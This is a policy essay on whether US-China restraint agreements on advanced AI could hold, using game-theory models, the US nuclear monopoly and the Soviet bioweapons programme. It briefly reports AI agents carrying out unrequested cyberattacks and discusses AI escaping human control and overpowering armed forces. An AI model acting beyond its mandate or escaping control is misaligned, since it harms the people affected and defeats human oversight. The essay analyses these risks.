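The United States once had a revolutionary weapon to itself. For just over four years, from the first American nuclear test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet one on 29 August 1949, nobody could retaliate in kind against an American nuclear attack. That lead was much longer than any AI company has today, and the Americans had no enemy nuclear weapons to find.

The United States also had very few atomic bombs. Its stockpile grew from about nine in 1946 to 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. For most of that period, a specialist team needed around two days to assemble one bomb, and only a few dozen bombers could carry them.

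The atomic bomb's clearest result was Japan's surrender within days of the attacks on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though historians still argue about how much the Soviet declaration of war contributed. After that, the United States gained surprisingly little from its nuclear monopoly. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, helped communists take power across Eastern Europe, and blockaded West Berlin in 1948. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain during the blockade, but they were not equipped to carry atomic bombs, and cargo aircraft carrying food and coal saved the city. The monopoly may have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but nobody can be sure that Stalin would otherwise have attacked. It probably also made Washington more willing to promise in 1949 to defend its allies there.

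Some Americans wanted to use the American nuclear monopoly to stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, wrote that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would not let any country build one unless the two were firmly allied. But Winter-Levy explains that American leaders thought the public would not tolerate the United States launching a surprise nuclear attack, and that they did not want to fight another war or be the aggressor.

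They had military reasons too. In May 1949 a committee led by the air force general Hubert Harmon studied a plan to drop atomic bombs on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill as many as 2.7 million people and reduce Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 per cent, but would not by itself force a surrender. The Soviet army could still advance into Western Europe. In effect, the Soviet Union could deter the United States without nuclear weapons by threatening its allies.

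American officials also misjudged how much time they had. In the summer of 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency still thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953. A government that expects its lead to last has little reason to take a terrible risk immediately. The United States learned that it had lost its lead only after the Soviet test, when an aircraft collected radioactive particles over the Pacific.

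The American nuclear monopoly suggests that a technological lead does not automatically turn into domination, but a lead in AI would differ in several ways. The Americans had few bombs, whereas AI is easy to copy. They also knew little about where the Soviet nuclear sites were, and finding hidden targets is one of the main things a military would want AI to do. An operation that disabled weapons without killing millions of people would meet weaker moral and political objections than the Harmon committee's plan. And a government that had already broken an agreement in pursuit of dominance might be less reluctant to attack than Truman's was.

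Other differences make domination through AI harder. China and Russia can retaliate with nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union could not do before 1949. After Hiroshima, everyone knew what the bomb could do, so the United States could gain some influence from it without using it again. A defector with a secret way to disarm its rival would gain no such influence until it revealed that the method existed, and the rival would then start moving its weapons.

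## Do the governments that would have to hold back believe in the prize?

A government tempted to break an AI agreement has to act on what it believes about its lead, and it could be as wrong as American intelligence was about how long the nuclear monopoly would last.

In the earlier toy example, suppose one country's leaders think a secret project has a 20 per cent chance of winning a position worth 10 per period for ever, when restraint is worth 3 per period and a race is worth 2. They value defection at 36.4 and restraint at 30, so they defect. If no such position exists, their country ends up with 22, and their rival ends up with 19 if it gets only 1 in the period when they cheat. Restraint would have given each country 30.

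Leaders may defect without being confident that the prize exists. In this example, the agreement breaks once the chance that the prize is real, multiplied by the chance of winning it if it is, passes 11 per cent. If a project has a one-in-five chance of winning, leaders will defect when they think the prize is at least 56 per cent likely to be real. If it has an even chance, 22 per cent is enough. Sceptics could convince a government that a decisive advantage is unlikely and still fail to stop it from defecting.

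### How the idea reached Washington

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, when China's State Council announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how companies used those fears. In 2018, for example, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. In 2021, a national commission under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's spending on AI.

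These were warnings about falling behind. The stronger idea, that whoever reached AGI first would dominate for good, became popular in policy circles after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, along with the beliefs that AGI was close and would arrive suddenly. The Biden administration had restricted China's access to advanced chips a month earlier. One of the people behind that policy, Jason Matheny, had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, so the idea may have had some influence before it was widely known. But an official who only wanted to slow China's military modernisation could have supported the same restrictions.

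Another official behind them, who later joined Anthropic, told a Senate committee that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough to extend America's lead (Chhabra, 2025).

The clearest endorsement of a race to AGI in an official document came in November 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme like the Manhattan Project to get AGI first. The commission only advises Congress, so its report shows that the idea had become respectable in Washington but not that the government had adopted it.

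The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of 2025 opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for "global dominance in AI", but it seeks that dominance mainly through fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres and the spread of American technology abroad. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology rather than China's. A country could win in that sense without gaining any way to make China obey it. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction.

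Politicians' remarks in 2026 went further. In June the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that America's biggest risk from AI was China getting ahead. Two days later, Senator Jim Banks called the contest a "moral race", and Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that AI could create superpowers (Quaggin, 2026, *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*). Banks and Mast were speaking at an event on export controls, which are easier to justify if China seems frightening.

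In September a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down. He replied that he wanted to keep America's lead because "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). Two weeks later he ruled out working with China on AI, saying, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). According to the Chinese news site Guancha, he predicted shortly afterwards that superintelligence would have one winner and one loser, and warned that joint work would leak American secrets (观察者网, *特朗普泼脏水*, 2026).

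When Trump talks about winning superintelligence, he may just mean today's AI industry. Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that he has ordered federal agencies to say "superintelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. Taken literally, a contest with one winner and one loser has a decisive prize, but he did not say in any of these remarks what the winner could do to the loser.

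His decisions are also hard to reconcile with a firm belief that AI offers a decisive advantage. In December 2025 he agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. If he had been sure that the first country to reach superintelligence would permanently dominate the other, he would have had a strong reason to refuse.

### What China seems to want

CNAS considers four interpretations of China's approach to AGI and concludes that the truth is probably a messy mix of all four. It finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but doesn't guide China's AI community as it does Silicon Valley's, and may never do so.

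Chinese policy documents mostly treat AI as a tool for the economy. AI Plus, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, is about using AI throughout industry and public services, and Transformer notes that it never mentions AGI or superintelligence. China's main economic planning agency has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. This fits Chan's account of policymakers who care more about using AI than about building AGI.

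China's latest five-year plan, published in March 2026, promises to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". The wording is cautious, and the Chinese term for AGI can also be translated as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", which sounds more like a versatile tool than a machine that replaces human thinking. American analysts could read too much or too little into the phrase, depending on whether they are looking for a race to AGI or for reassurance.

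Some Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap that went beyond AGI to superintelligence. Alibaba planned to spend about $53 billion over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025. But Chan attributes part of the gap between Chinese and American companies to China's shortage of chips and capital, so Alibaba's lower spending is weak evidence of what it would do if it had more of both.

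Scientific opinion in China is also more divided. Many American laboratories expect to reach AGI mainly by training larger models with more computing power. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, argue that true AGI would have to act in the physical world. If they are right, a secret data centre would not be enough to build it.

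The Chinese government has made an enormous effort in one area, making its own chips. Chan compares this effort to the Manhattan Project, and the five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American export controls. A country racing to AGI would need to make such an effort, but so would a country that wanted AI in every factory and had learned that Washington could cut off its chip supply.

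Most of this evidence is public statements, and a government planning a secret AGI project would have good reason to talk about factories and hospitals instead. Actions are harder to fake, and Transformer reports that Beijing has made no concerted move to pool the country's computing power, which a serious state-led AGI project would probably require. This is the best evidence against such a project, though it doesn't rule out a small one or a change of policy next year.

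Americans have also been too quick to see a Chinese AGI project. In 2017 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch. Transformer discloses that its main funder also supports some of the think tanks that shaped Biden's China policy, so its criticism of that policy at least doesn't serve its backers.

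### Companies that want to slow down, but not too much

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has long argued that America needs a large lead in AI. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, he worried that if America and China were level at every stage, it would be rational for both to keep pushing ahead. In a newspaper article he co-wrote, Amodei (2025) urged the incoming Trump administration to secure a "historic advantage". He had also proposed that democracies offer the benefits of their superior AI to authoritarian countries that became democratic and confront the others with a stronger military, an advantage close to what Bostrom calls decisive.

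In September 2026 he called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody had asked for. He proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, and that democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress and then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Training would continue, but companies would spend more time making each model safe.

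*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) describes Amodei's plan, in which democracies could slow down on their own only by the length of their lead over Chinese projects. He fears that if they slowed by more, China could pull ahead and dominate them militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. He therefore seems to value a lead partly because it gives democracies time to work on safety. A country that used its whole lead this way would end up level with its rival, with no advantage left to dominate it.

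The United States probably doesn't have a long enough lead over China to slow down alone for a year or two. Amodei thinks that much extra time before AI becomes critically powerful could greatly reduce the risk, but the best public Chinese models are only about two to eight months behind. To get the rest of that time, the United States would have to lengthen its lead or persuade China to slow down too. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* argues that democracies must lead in AI, and The Decoder reports that its preferred scenario gives the United States a lead of 12 to 24 months through tighter controls on chips and distillation. That lead would be about long enough, but China would be unlikely to agree to slow down after the United States had spent years trying to keep it behind.

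Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), written in November, keeps both aims. It calls for coordinating with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", and for speed limits that would stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. It rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build AI first.

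Later that month, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Laboratories would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and could pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Under this system, a lead would be worth less because the leader would have to wait at each limit while the others caught up. A lead would again be worth a great deal if a strong laboratory stayed outside the agreement.

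Both proposals come from companies with a lot of money at stake. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that preserved everyone's position would suit the company in the lead. This conflict of interest is a good reason not to let the companies write the rules, but it has little bearing on whether Amodei is right about China.

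Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on AI and education, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks what China would lead in, by how much and for how long, and how a better model would bring military domination when drones also need minerals, factories and trained crews. He also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by warning that AI may escape human control and then assuming that China's AI would obey Beijing.

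The second criticism is only partly fair, because Amodei mentions that Chinese projects might lose control, and treats domination as the danger if they don't. The first is stronger, because America would still have its nuclear weapons against the drones Amodei describes, and China might build more drones than America even with slightly worse models. The same doubts apply to an American lead. Anyone who thinks a few months' lead would let China dominate America has to explain why America's present lead has not let it dominate China.

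### Talks in 2026

The two governments have nonetheless started talking about AI. When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) confirmed a few days later. Bessent had already announced the dialogue, a month before he named a Chinese lead as the biggest risk. According to The Standard, little cooperation followed the last comparable step, in 2024, when Xi and Joe Biden agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

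The United States and China seem to have wanted different things from their earlier talks on AI. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China treated the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like its climate talks with Washington, while the White House and the State Department treated the AI talks as a national security matter.

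At their September summit in Washington, the leaders also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. That could keep an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it doesn't limit anyone's research. Before the meeting, Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). China's foreign ministry, by contrast, says it wants a global system of AI governance with the United Nations at its centre.

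Days after the summit, Trump published an accord with six American technology companies that asks them to control and audit their own systems. He called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The leaders also talk differently about the dangers of AI. Trump has compared warnings about AI to "hoaxes" such as climate change, while Xi has said that AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). If both mean what they say, Trump expects more from winning than Xi does and fears losing control of AI less. Either difference would make the United States more tempted to defect than China.

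### If only one side expects to win

The American and Chinese governments probably don't hold the same belief about the prize today. Many American officials talk about AI as a contest that one country will win, while most Chinese policy treats it as a technology that every country will use. But officials within each government disagree, and Chinese leaders' private views are largely unknown.

In the toy example, inspectors could deter a government that believes in the prize and has a 20 per cent chance of winning it only if they stopped about 44 per cent of secret projects in time, which would cut that chance to 11 per cent. A sceptical government, which thinks winning is worth no more than an ordinary race, would hold back without inspections. But the believer is unlikely to accept an arrangement without them, because it will probably assume that its rival secretly wants the same prize.

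The sceptic may also cheat, even though it thinks the prize is imaginary. It gets 19 if the other side surprises it and 22 if it breaks the agreement first, so it has a reason to move first if it becomes convinced that the believer is about to defect. To prevent this, the believer has to convince the sceptic that it will keep the agreement, which is difficult when its leaders keep saying that the winner takes everything.

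The United States, the likely believer in the prize, could also expect the longer lead from cheating, which makes things worse. Bauschard writes that a large American lead could look to Beijing like a closing window. He cites FP Analytics, which warned in a 2025 report that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort before the advantage became permanent.

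A government that is ahead and believes in the prize may also refuse to sign any agreement, because a leader who expects to win gives up more by stopping than one who expects a draw. The government that is behind can be just as suspicious of an offer to slow down. *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that within days of Amodei's first essay, Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that helps China and Chinese state media called it an American strategy of containment.

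China's doubts about the prize could make some agreements easier. If Beijing mainly wants AI in factories and hospitals, it would lose little by halting the training of more powerful models, provided it could keep using the ones it has. But it would probably reject a halt combined with export controls that limited how widely it could use those models.

Those doubts may not last. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant there said its opening line made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules. American policy has also changed Chinese priorities before. Chan finds that two rounds of American controls turned a long-standing effort to make chips into a national emergency programme. If Beijing came to believe in a decisive prize because Washington kept insisting on one,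 an agreement that relied on China's lack of interest would fail. Inspections would therefore have to be strong enough from the start to deter both governments even if both believed in the prize.

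## Would restraint hold if there were no decisive prize?

If the American and Chinese governments both became convinced that no lead in AI would let either dominate the other, they would lose their strongest reason to break an agreement. In the earlier toy example, when the prize was worth no more than an ordinary race, the temptation to defect stayed constant and well below zero, however close a breakthrough came. But that example assumed that both countries prefer restraint to a race, and that if one cheats, the other notices after one period. If either assumption fails, they may still race even if neither expects a decisive victory.

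### Racing for ordinary profits

Fudenberg and Koh study two AI firms with nothing decisive to win. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop its AI, from a complete stop to full speed. Safety research advances steadily at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. Only when the more advanced firm is ahead of safety research do both firms risk a disaster, which would end their profits for good. Until a disaster happens, a firm's profits rise with its own capability at a rate α and fall with its rival's at a smaller rate β. A firm that pulls ahead never gains the power to shut its rival down.

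The firms' choices depend on λ, the yearly risk of disaster during a race. If the risk grows as the race goes on, Fudenberg and Koh set λ to the constant risk that would make the race equally valuable. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies that neither firm would gain by abandoning alone. The last column of the table uses invented numbers: developing at full speed raises a firm's own profits by 10 per cent a year and lowers its rival's by 8 per cent, and safety research moves at half speed.

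| Equilibrium | Yearly risk of disaster | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Only racing | below (1 − g)(α − β) | below 1% |
| Racing or keeping to the safe pace | between the two limits | 1% to 5% |
| Only keeping to the safe pace | above (1 − g)α | above 5% |

Profits grow by 2 per cent a year if both firms race and by 1 per cent if both keep to the safe pace. When the risk is below 1 per cent a year, the extra growth is worth more to the firms than the safety. A firm that races gets at least the value of a mutual race, whatever the other does, so neither will settle permanently for less.

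Between 1 and 5 per cent, both firms would be better off at the safe pace, but they can still get stuck in a race. If one races from a level start, the other cannot reduce the danger by slowing down, because the risk depends on whichever firm is further ahead. Above 5 per cent, a firm that is ahead would rather slow down even if its rival keeps racing, because slowing costs it 5 points of profit growth a year, which is less than the risk it avoids.

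So racing can be the only equilibrium even though nobody wins decisively. But then the firms have no agreement to break, since both prefer the race, partly because they count a disaster only as the end of their own profits. Everyone else might want them to stop at a much lower level of risk.

When both firms prefer the safe pace, they can keep to it by threatening to race for ever after any breach, provided each can see the other's progress immediately. Fudenberg and Koh then add a delay between building a model and revealing it. A firm that cheats can use the delay to build a lead that its rival, racing at the same top speed, will never close, and that lead brings higher profits until a disaster happens. In the example, if the firms also discount future profits by 5 per cent a year, restraint holds with a delay of up to 14 years when racing would carry a 3 per cent yearly risk of disaster,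 but with a delay of only up to 15 months when the risk would be 1.2 per cent.

The model contains no breakthrough, and a given lead raises profits by the same percentage whenever a firm gains it, so cheating is as attractive in the tenth year as in the first. This supports the view that temptation does not peak without a special prize, but it also shows that restraint can fail even when there is no such prize.

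### From firms to governments

Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. They note that firms would find the safe pace easier to sustain if they counted society's losses from a disaster. A government would lose much more than future profits in a disaster, so in this respect governments should find the safe pace easier to sustain than firms do.

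Stronger rivalry can make restraint possible at lower levels of risk. Suppose each government cares mainly about its position relative to the other, so that a rival's progress hurts almost as much as its own progress helps. Both then gain very little from racing together. If the loss from a rival's full-speed development rises from 8 to 9.5 per cent a year, the risk below which racing is the only equilibrium falls from 1 to 0.25 per cent. In this model, the main obstacle to restraint at low levels of risk is that faster AI would make both sides richer. The 5 per cent limit does not change, however, so rivals who would both prefer the safe pace could still end up racing.

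Governments can also sabotage each other, which the firms in this model cannot do. In Root's model of the United States and China, cooperation produces the most economic growth, but in a single round each side does best by sabotaging the other.

A government would find it hard to reach the safe pace the way Fudenberg and Koh's firms do. The leading firm stops, or slows to the speed of safety research, until its rival catches up, and then both continue together. If safety research is too far behind, the leader never stops. An American president who sees the country's lead as its main protection would probably refuse to let China catch up.

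### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union broke an arms agreement for a prize that fell well short of domination. The United States renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and Britain proposed a treaty to ban them. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, published by CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, explains that the Americans and Soviets removed on-site inspections from the British draft. At the end of 1971, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union signed the treaty the following April and was in violation from the day it took effect in March 1975.

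The Soviet documents that would explain this decision are still secret, so Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, reconstructs the reasons from interviews with the programme's former scientists and studies of Soviet military planning. Around 1970 the Soviet General Staff believed the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons and would recover better from a nuclear war. Plague or smallpox that resisted existing medicines could kill Americans who had survived the missiles. Many of the scientists thought China, with its much larger population, was the intended target.

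Zilinskas writes that the Soviet General Staff saw biological weapons as a "potentially decisive factor" in some kinds of war, so it may not have considered the prize small. But these weapons could not have stopped American missiles, and in the war that worried the planners most, much of the Soviet Union would have been in ruins before the weapons brought any advantage.

The programme also benefited people who had little interest in using the weapons. Soviet biology was far behind in genetic engineering, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who advised the Politburo, wanted money to catch up. He seems to have concluded that the leadership would pay for weapons much more readily than for medicines. Some defence officials thought the country's growing nuclear arsenal made biological weapons unnecessary, and according to a CISSM presentation (2019), the defence ministry was unenthusiastic about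 the expansion. Even when a prize is modest for a country, a few people can therefore have enough to gain from it to persuade the country's leaders to pursue it.

The treaty made cheating more attractive. CISSM lists the chance of a one-sided advantage among the Soviet motives, since the Americans had just closed their programme. Without inspections, the Soviet leaders also had little reason to expect exposure. The KGB instead told scientists that the Americans were secretly continuing their programme, and American agents had fed Soviet intelligence false reports to that effect until 1971. No available Soviet document mentions those reports, so they may not have influenced the decision.

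The Soviet Union cheated successfully for about 18 years. An anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk in 1979 raised suspicions, but Soviet officials blamed other causes, and Western governments got firm evidence only when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of the institutes, defected in 1989. By then the programme had achieved surprisingly little of military use. It had stockpiled only older, unmodified agents, and its genetically engineered agents were ready by about 1990, shortly before the country collapsed. Historians still don't know how the armed forces meant to use any of them.

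The programme also continued after some Soviet leaders wanted it ended. Mikhail Gorbachev gave up tens of thousands of tanks and whole classes of missiles, and the Politburo was discussing the destruction of the biological stockpiles by 1986, but advanced research continued and Soviet officials went on lying about it. Boris Yeltsin ordered the programme to end in April 1992 and then complained that officials were keeping information from him. So even a sincere promise by Xi or Trump would be weak evidence of what a secret laboratory was doing.

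This case is closer to steady cheating than to a sudden breakout. Genetic engineering arrived just as the treaty did, which affected the timing of the cheating, but the leaders expected useful results only over many years.

### Sudden breakout and steady cheating

A small gain is enough to justify steady cheating if exposure is unlikely. Suppose that in the earlier toy example, where restraint is worth 3 per period, a violation adds 0.1 per period while it stays hidden, and exposure starts a permanent race. Cheating is then worthwhile if the chance of exposure in each period is below about 1.1 per cent. Without inspections, a government might well think its chance was that low. If inspectors had even a 5 per cent chance of finding the violation in each period, cheating would no longer be worthwhile.

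Inspectors also get more chances to find a violation that lasts for years. A system with a 10 per cent chance of finding a secret project each year has about a 65 per cent chance of finding it within ten years, but only 5 per cent within six months. Inspections that would deter steady cheating might therefore be almost useless against a breakout lasting a few months. If there is no decisive prize, a short breakout is seldom worth attempting, and modest inspections may be all an agreement needs.

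Steady cheating is less dangerous than a breakout as long as each violation stays small, but with AI, small violations can add up. A government that allowed only a little secret research each year might build up a stock of training methods that it could combine with its declared chips when the agreement ended. This would shorten a later breakout and leave its rival less time to respond. If a decisive prize turned out to exist after all, the temptation to break out could therefore peak years after the cheating began.

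Small violations may also be the hardest to find. The Soviet Union hid its programme inside a civilian biotechnology industry, and the programme's institutes did some civilian work as cover. Katzke and Futerman draw on research suggesting that arms control works best when inspectors can easily tell military uses of a technology from civilian ones, and when the technology is not integrated into the rest of the economy. They think a project to build superintelligence would meet both conditions because it would need enormous data centres. They acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, could make such a project harder to recognise. Secret improvements to models that a country already uses would be hard to recognise even without these changes.

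### Could a decisive prize help restraint?

Restraint might be possible even with a decisive prize, just as it can fail with a small one. The case for racing assumes that the first superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that these same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous for the country that starts it.

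A nuclear-armed rival might also launch a preventive attack, perhaps on data centres or chip factories. The racing country could avoid this only if it kept its project secret, or if its rival overlooked the threat from the project or expected to win the race itself. Katzke and Futerman think secrecy is unlikely at the necessary scale. A rival that overlooked the threat would not be racing, so there would be no need to beat it. A rival that expected to win would have to be so close behind that the leader had no time to spare for safety.

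Such an advantage probably requires fast progress, which makes loss of control more likely. An uncontrolled AI would be more powerful than its own country's armed forces. Even if the developers kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their fellow citizens as easily as foreigners. Katzke and Futerman therefore think an American victory could end the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

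If these dangers are large enough, the countries face a trust dilemma, in which each prefers to hold back if the other does but to race if the other races. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, a mutual race 1, racing alone 2 and being left behind 0. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it sees more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival is doing so, which means inspections could be far from perfect.

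The low threshold depends heavily on the value of racing alone. If that value were 9, a country would need to be more than 50 per cent sure of its rival's restraint, and if it were more than 10, the countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman give reasons for a low value, but these are weaker for some defectors than for others. A leader who expects to control the superintelligence may not mind the concentration of power at home, and one who believes a breakout can stay hidden has less reason to fear an attack. They also treat each government as a single rational player, which was a poor description of the Soviet Union in the 1980s.

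A 2026 essay, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, makes a similar case with fewer assumptions. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If one does, it wins W, unless it loses control of its AI, in which case both sides lose D. Let q be the chance of losing control. Against a rival that has paused, building pays

(1 − q)W − qD.

This is negative when q is greater than W/(W + D), and each side then prefers to pause as long as the other does. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10 per cent. According to the essay, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the risk at 10 per cent or more. Grace (2026) likewise argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor.

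A larger prize still makes restraint harder. Doubling W raises the threshold from 10 to about 18 per cent, and if winning is as good as disaster is bad, the threshold rises to 50 per cent. One reader of the essay suggested that leaders might value winning very highly because superintelligence could greatly extend their lives. In Roussel and colleagues' model, too, a larger prize makes restraint harder.

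The formula also implies that safety research could undermine a pause. If researchers reduced the chance of losing control from 20 per cent to 5, a pause that had rested on mutual fear would become a prisoner's dilemma. The temptation to defect could then be strongest when the control problem seemed nearly solved, even if nobody had built a more capable model. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research makes restraint easier, because the firms may advance as quickly as safety allows. This is a good reason for an agreement to loosen as safety improves instead of banning progress indefinitely.

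### Slightly above the limit

An agreement with adjustable limits gives governments more opportunities to cheat in small ways. A common objection to plans such as *AI 2040* is that each side would still gain some power by slightly exceeding the agreed limit. Governments that became more afraid of AI would choose a lower limit, but they would then have the same reason to exceed it.

A simple model shows how far this is true. Suppose a country gains k for each unit by which its AI exceeds its rival's, and the danger to both is c/2 times the square of the most advanced system's capability. If they set the limit at the level that is best for both, a country that cheats gains k per unit from its first small step over the limit, however large c is. Each further step adds more danger, so the cheat does best by exceeding the limit by k/c units, for a total gain of k²/(2c). If c doubles, both the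 best violation and the gain from it halve.

So fear makes large violations less attractive, but it doesn't remove the temptation to cheat slightly. If the danger jumps at a particular level of capability, a limit just below that level could remove that temptation too. Nobody has reliably located such a level, and each side's engineers would have a reason to claim it is higher. Governments also sometimes keep promises they would gain by breaking, though an agreement about superintelligence probably shouldn't rely on that.

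### Promises about how a winner would behave

Another way to strengthen an agreement is to make losing less frightening. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if powerful AI gave it the chance. They call this "restraint", meaning restraint in using AI rather than a halt to developing it. Their aim is to prevent a frightened rival from starting a war, but the same assurances could also support an agreement to halt development.

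In the essay's model, the threshold for q assumes the rival has paused, so making defeat less terrible does not change it, but it does change how much each side has to trust the other. Suppose winning is worth 1, disaster is worth −9, the winner has a 20 per cent chance of losing control, and each side has an even chance of winning a race.

| What losing to the rival is worth | How sure a country must be that its rival has paused |
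|---|---|
| −5 | 71% |
| −1 | 44% |
| 0 | 29% |

If both governments could credibly promise to leave a defeated rival alone, much weaker inspections could therefore support the same agreement.

Such a promise is hard to make believable. It has to hold after the winner has become far more powerful and may no longer care much about its reputation, and it has to survive changes of government. Spending money now to prove good intentions doesn't help, because an aggressive state would spend the same amount for a chance to dominate. Patell and Guest suggest combining several measures, such as giving Congress more control over the use of force, writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that AI systems follow, and building weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. The last would require technology that does not yet exist.

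Their most concrete proposal is for the United States to keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. An aggressive government with powerful AI might try to take them back, but it would have to strike the host and the rival at the same time. China could do the same with its own chips. Each country could also agree to forfeit its chips if it broke the halt, which would penalise defection directly.

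Rivals are unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible and whether the United States would use one, so even imperfect assurances might reduce their fear enough to stop them from attacking. And if they expect to catch up in a few years, they need protection only until then. But both governments would have to arrange the assurances before any breach, because few would believe a new promise from a state that had just broken one.

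Reassurance can also weaken the agreement. Katzke and Futerman expect much of the enforcement to come from fear of war, and a rival that no longer feared domination would have less reason to attack or sabotage a secret project. A government tempted mainly by the prize might then find it safer to defect. Assurances about a winner's conduct are therefore most useful if governments would defect mainly because they fear losing.
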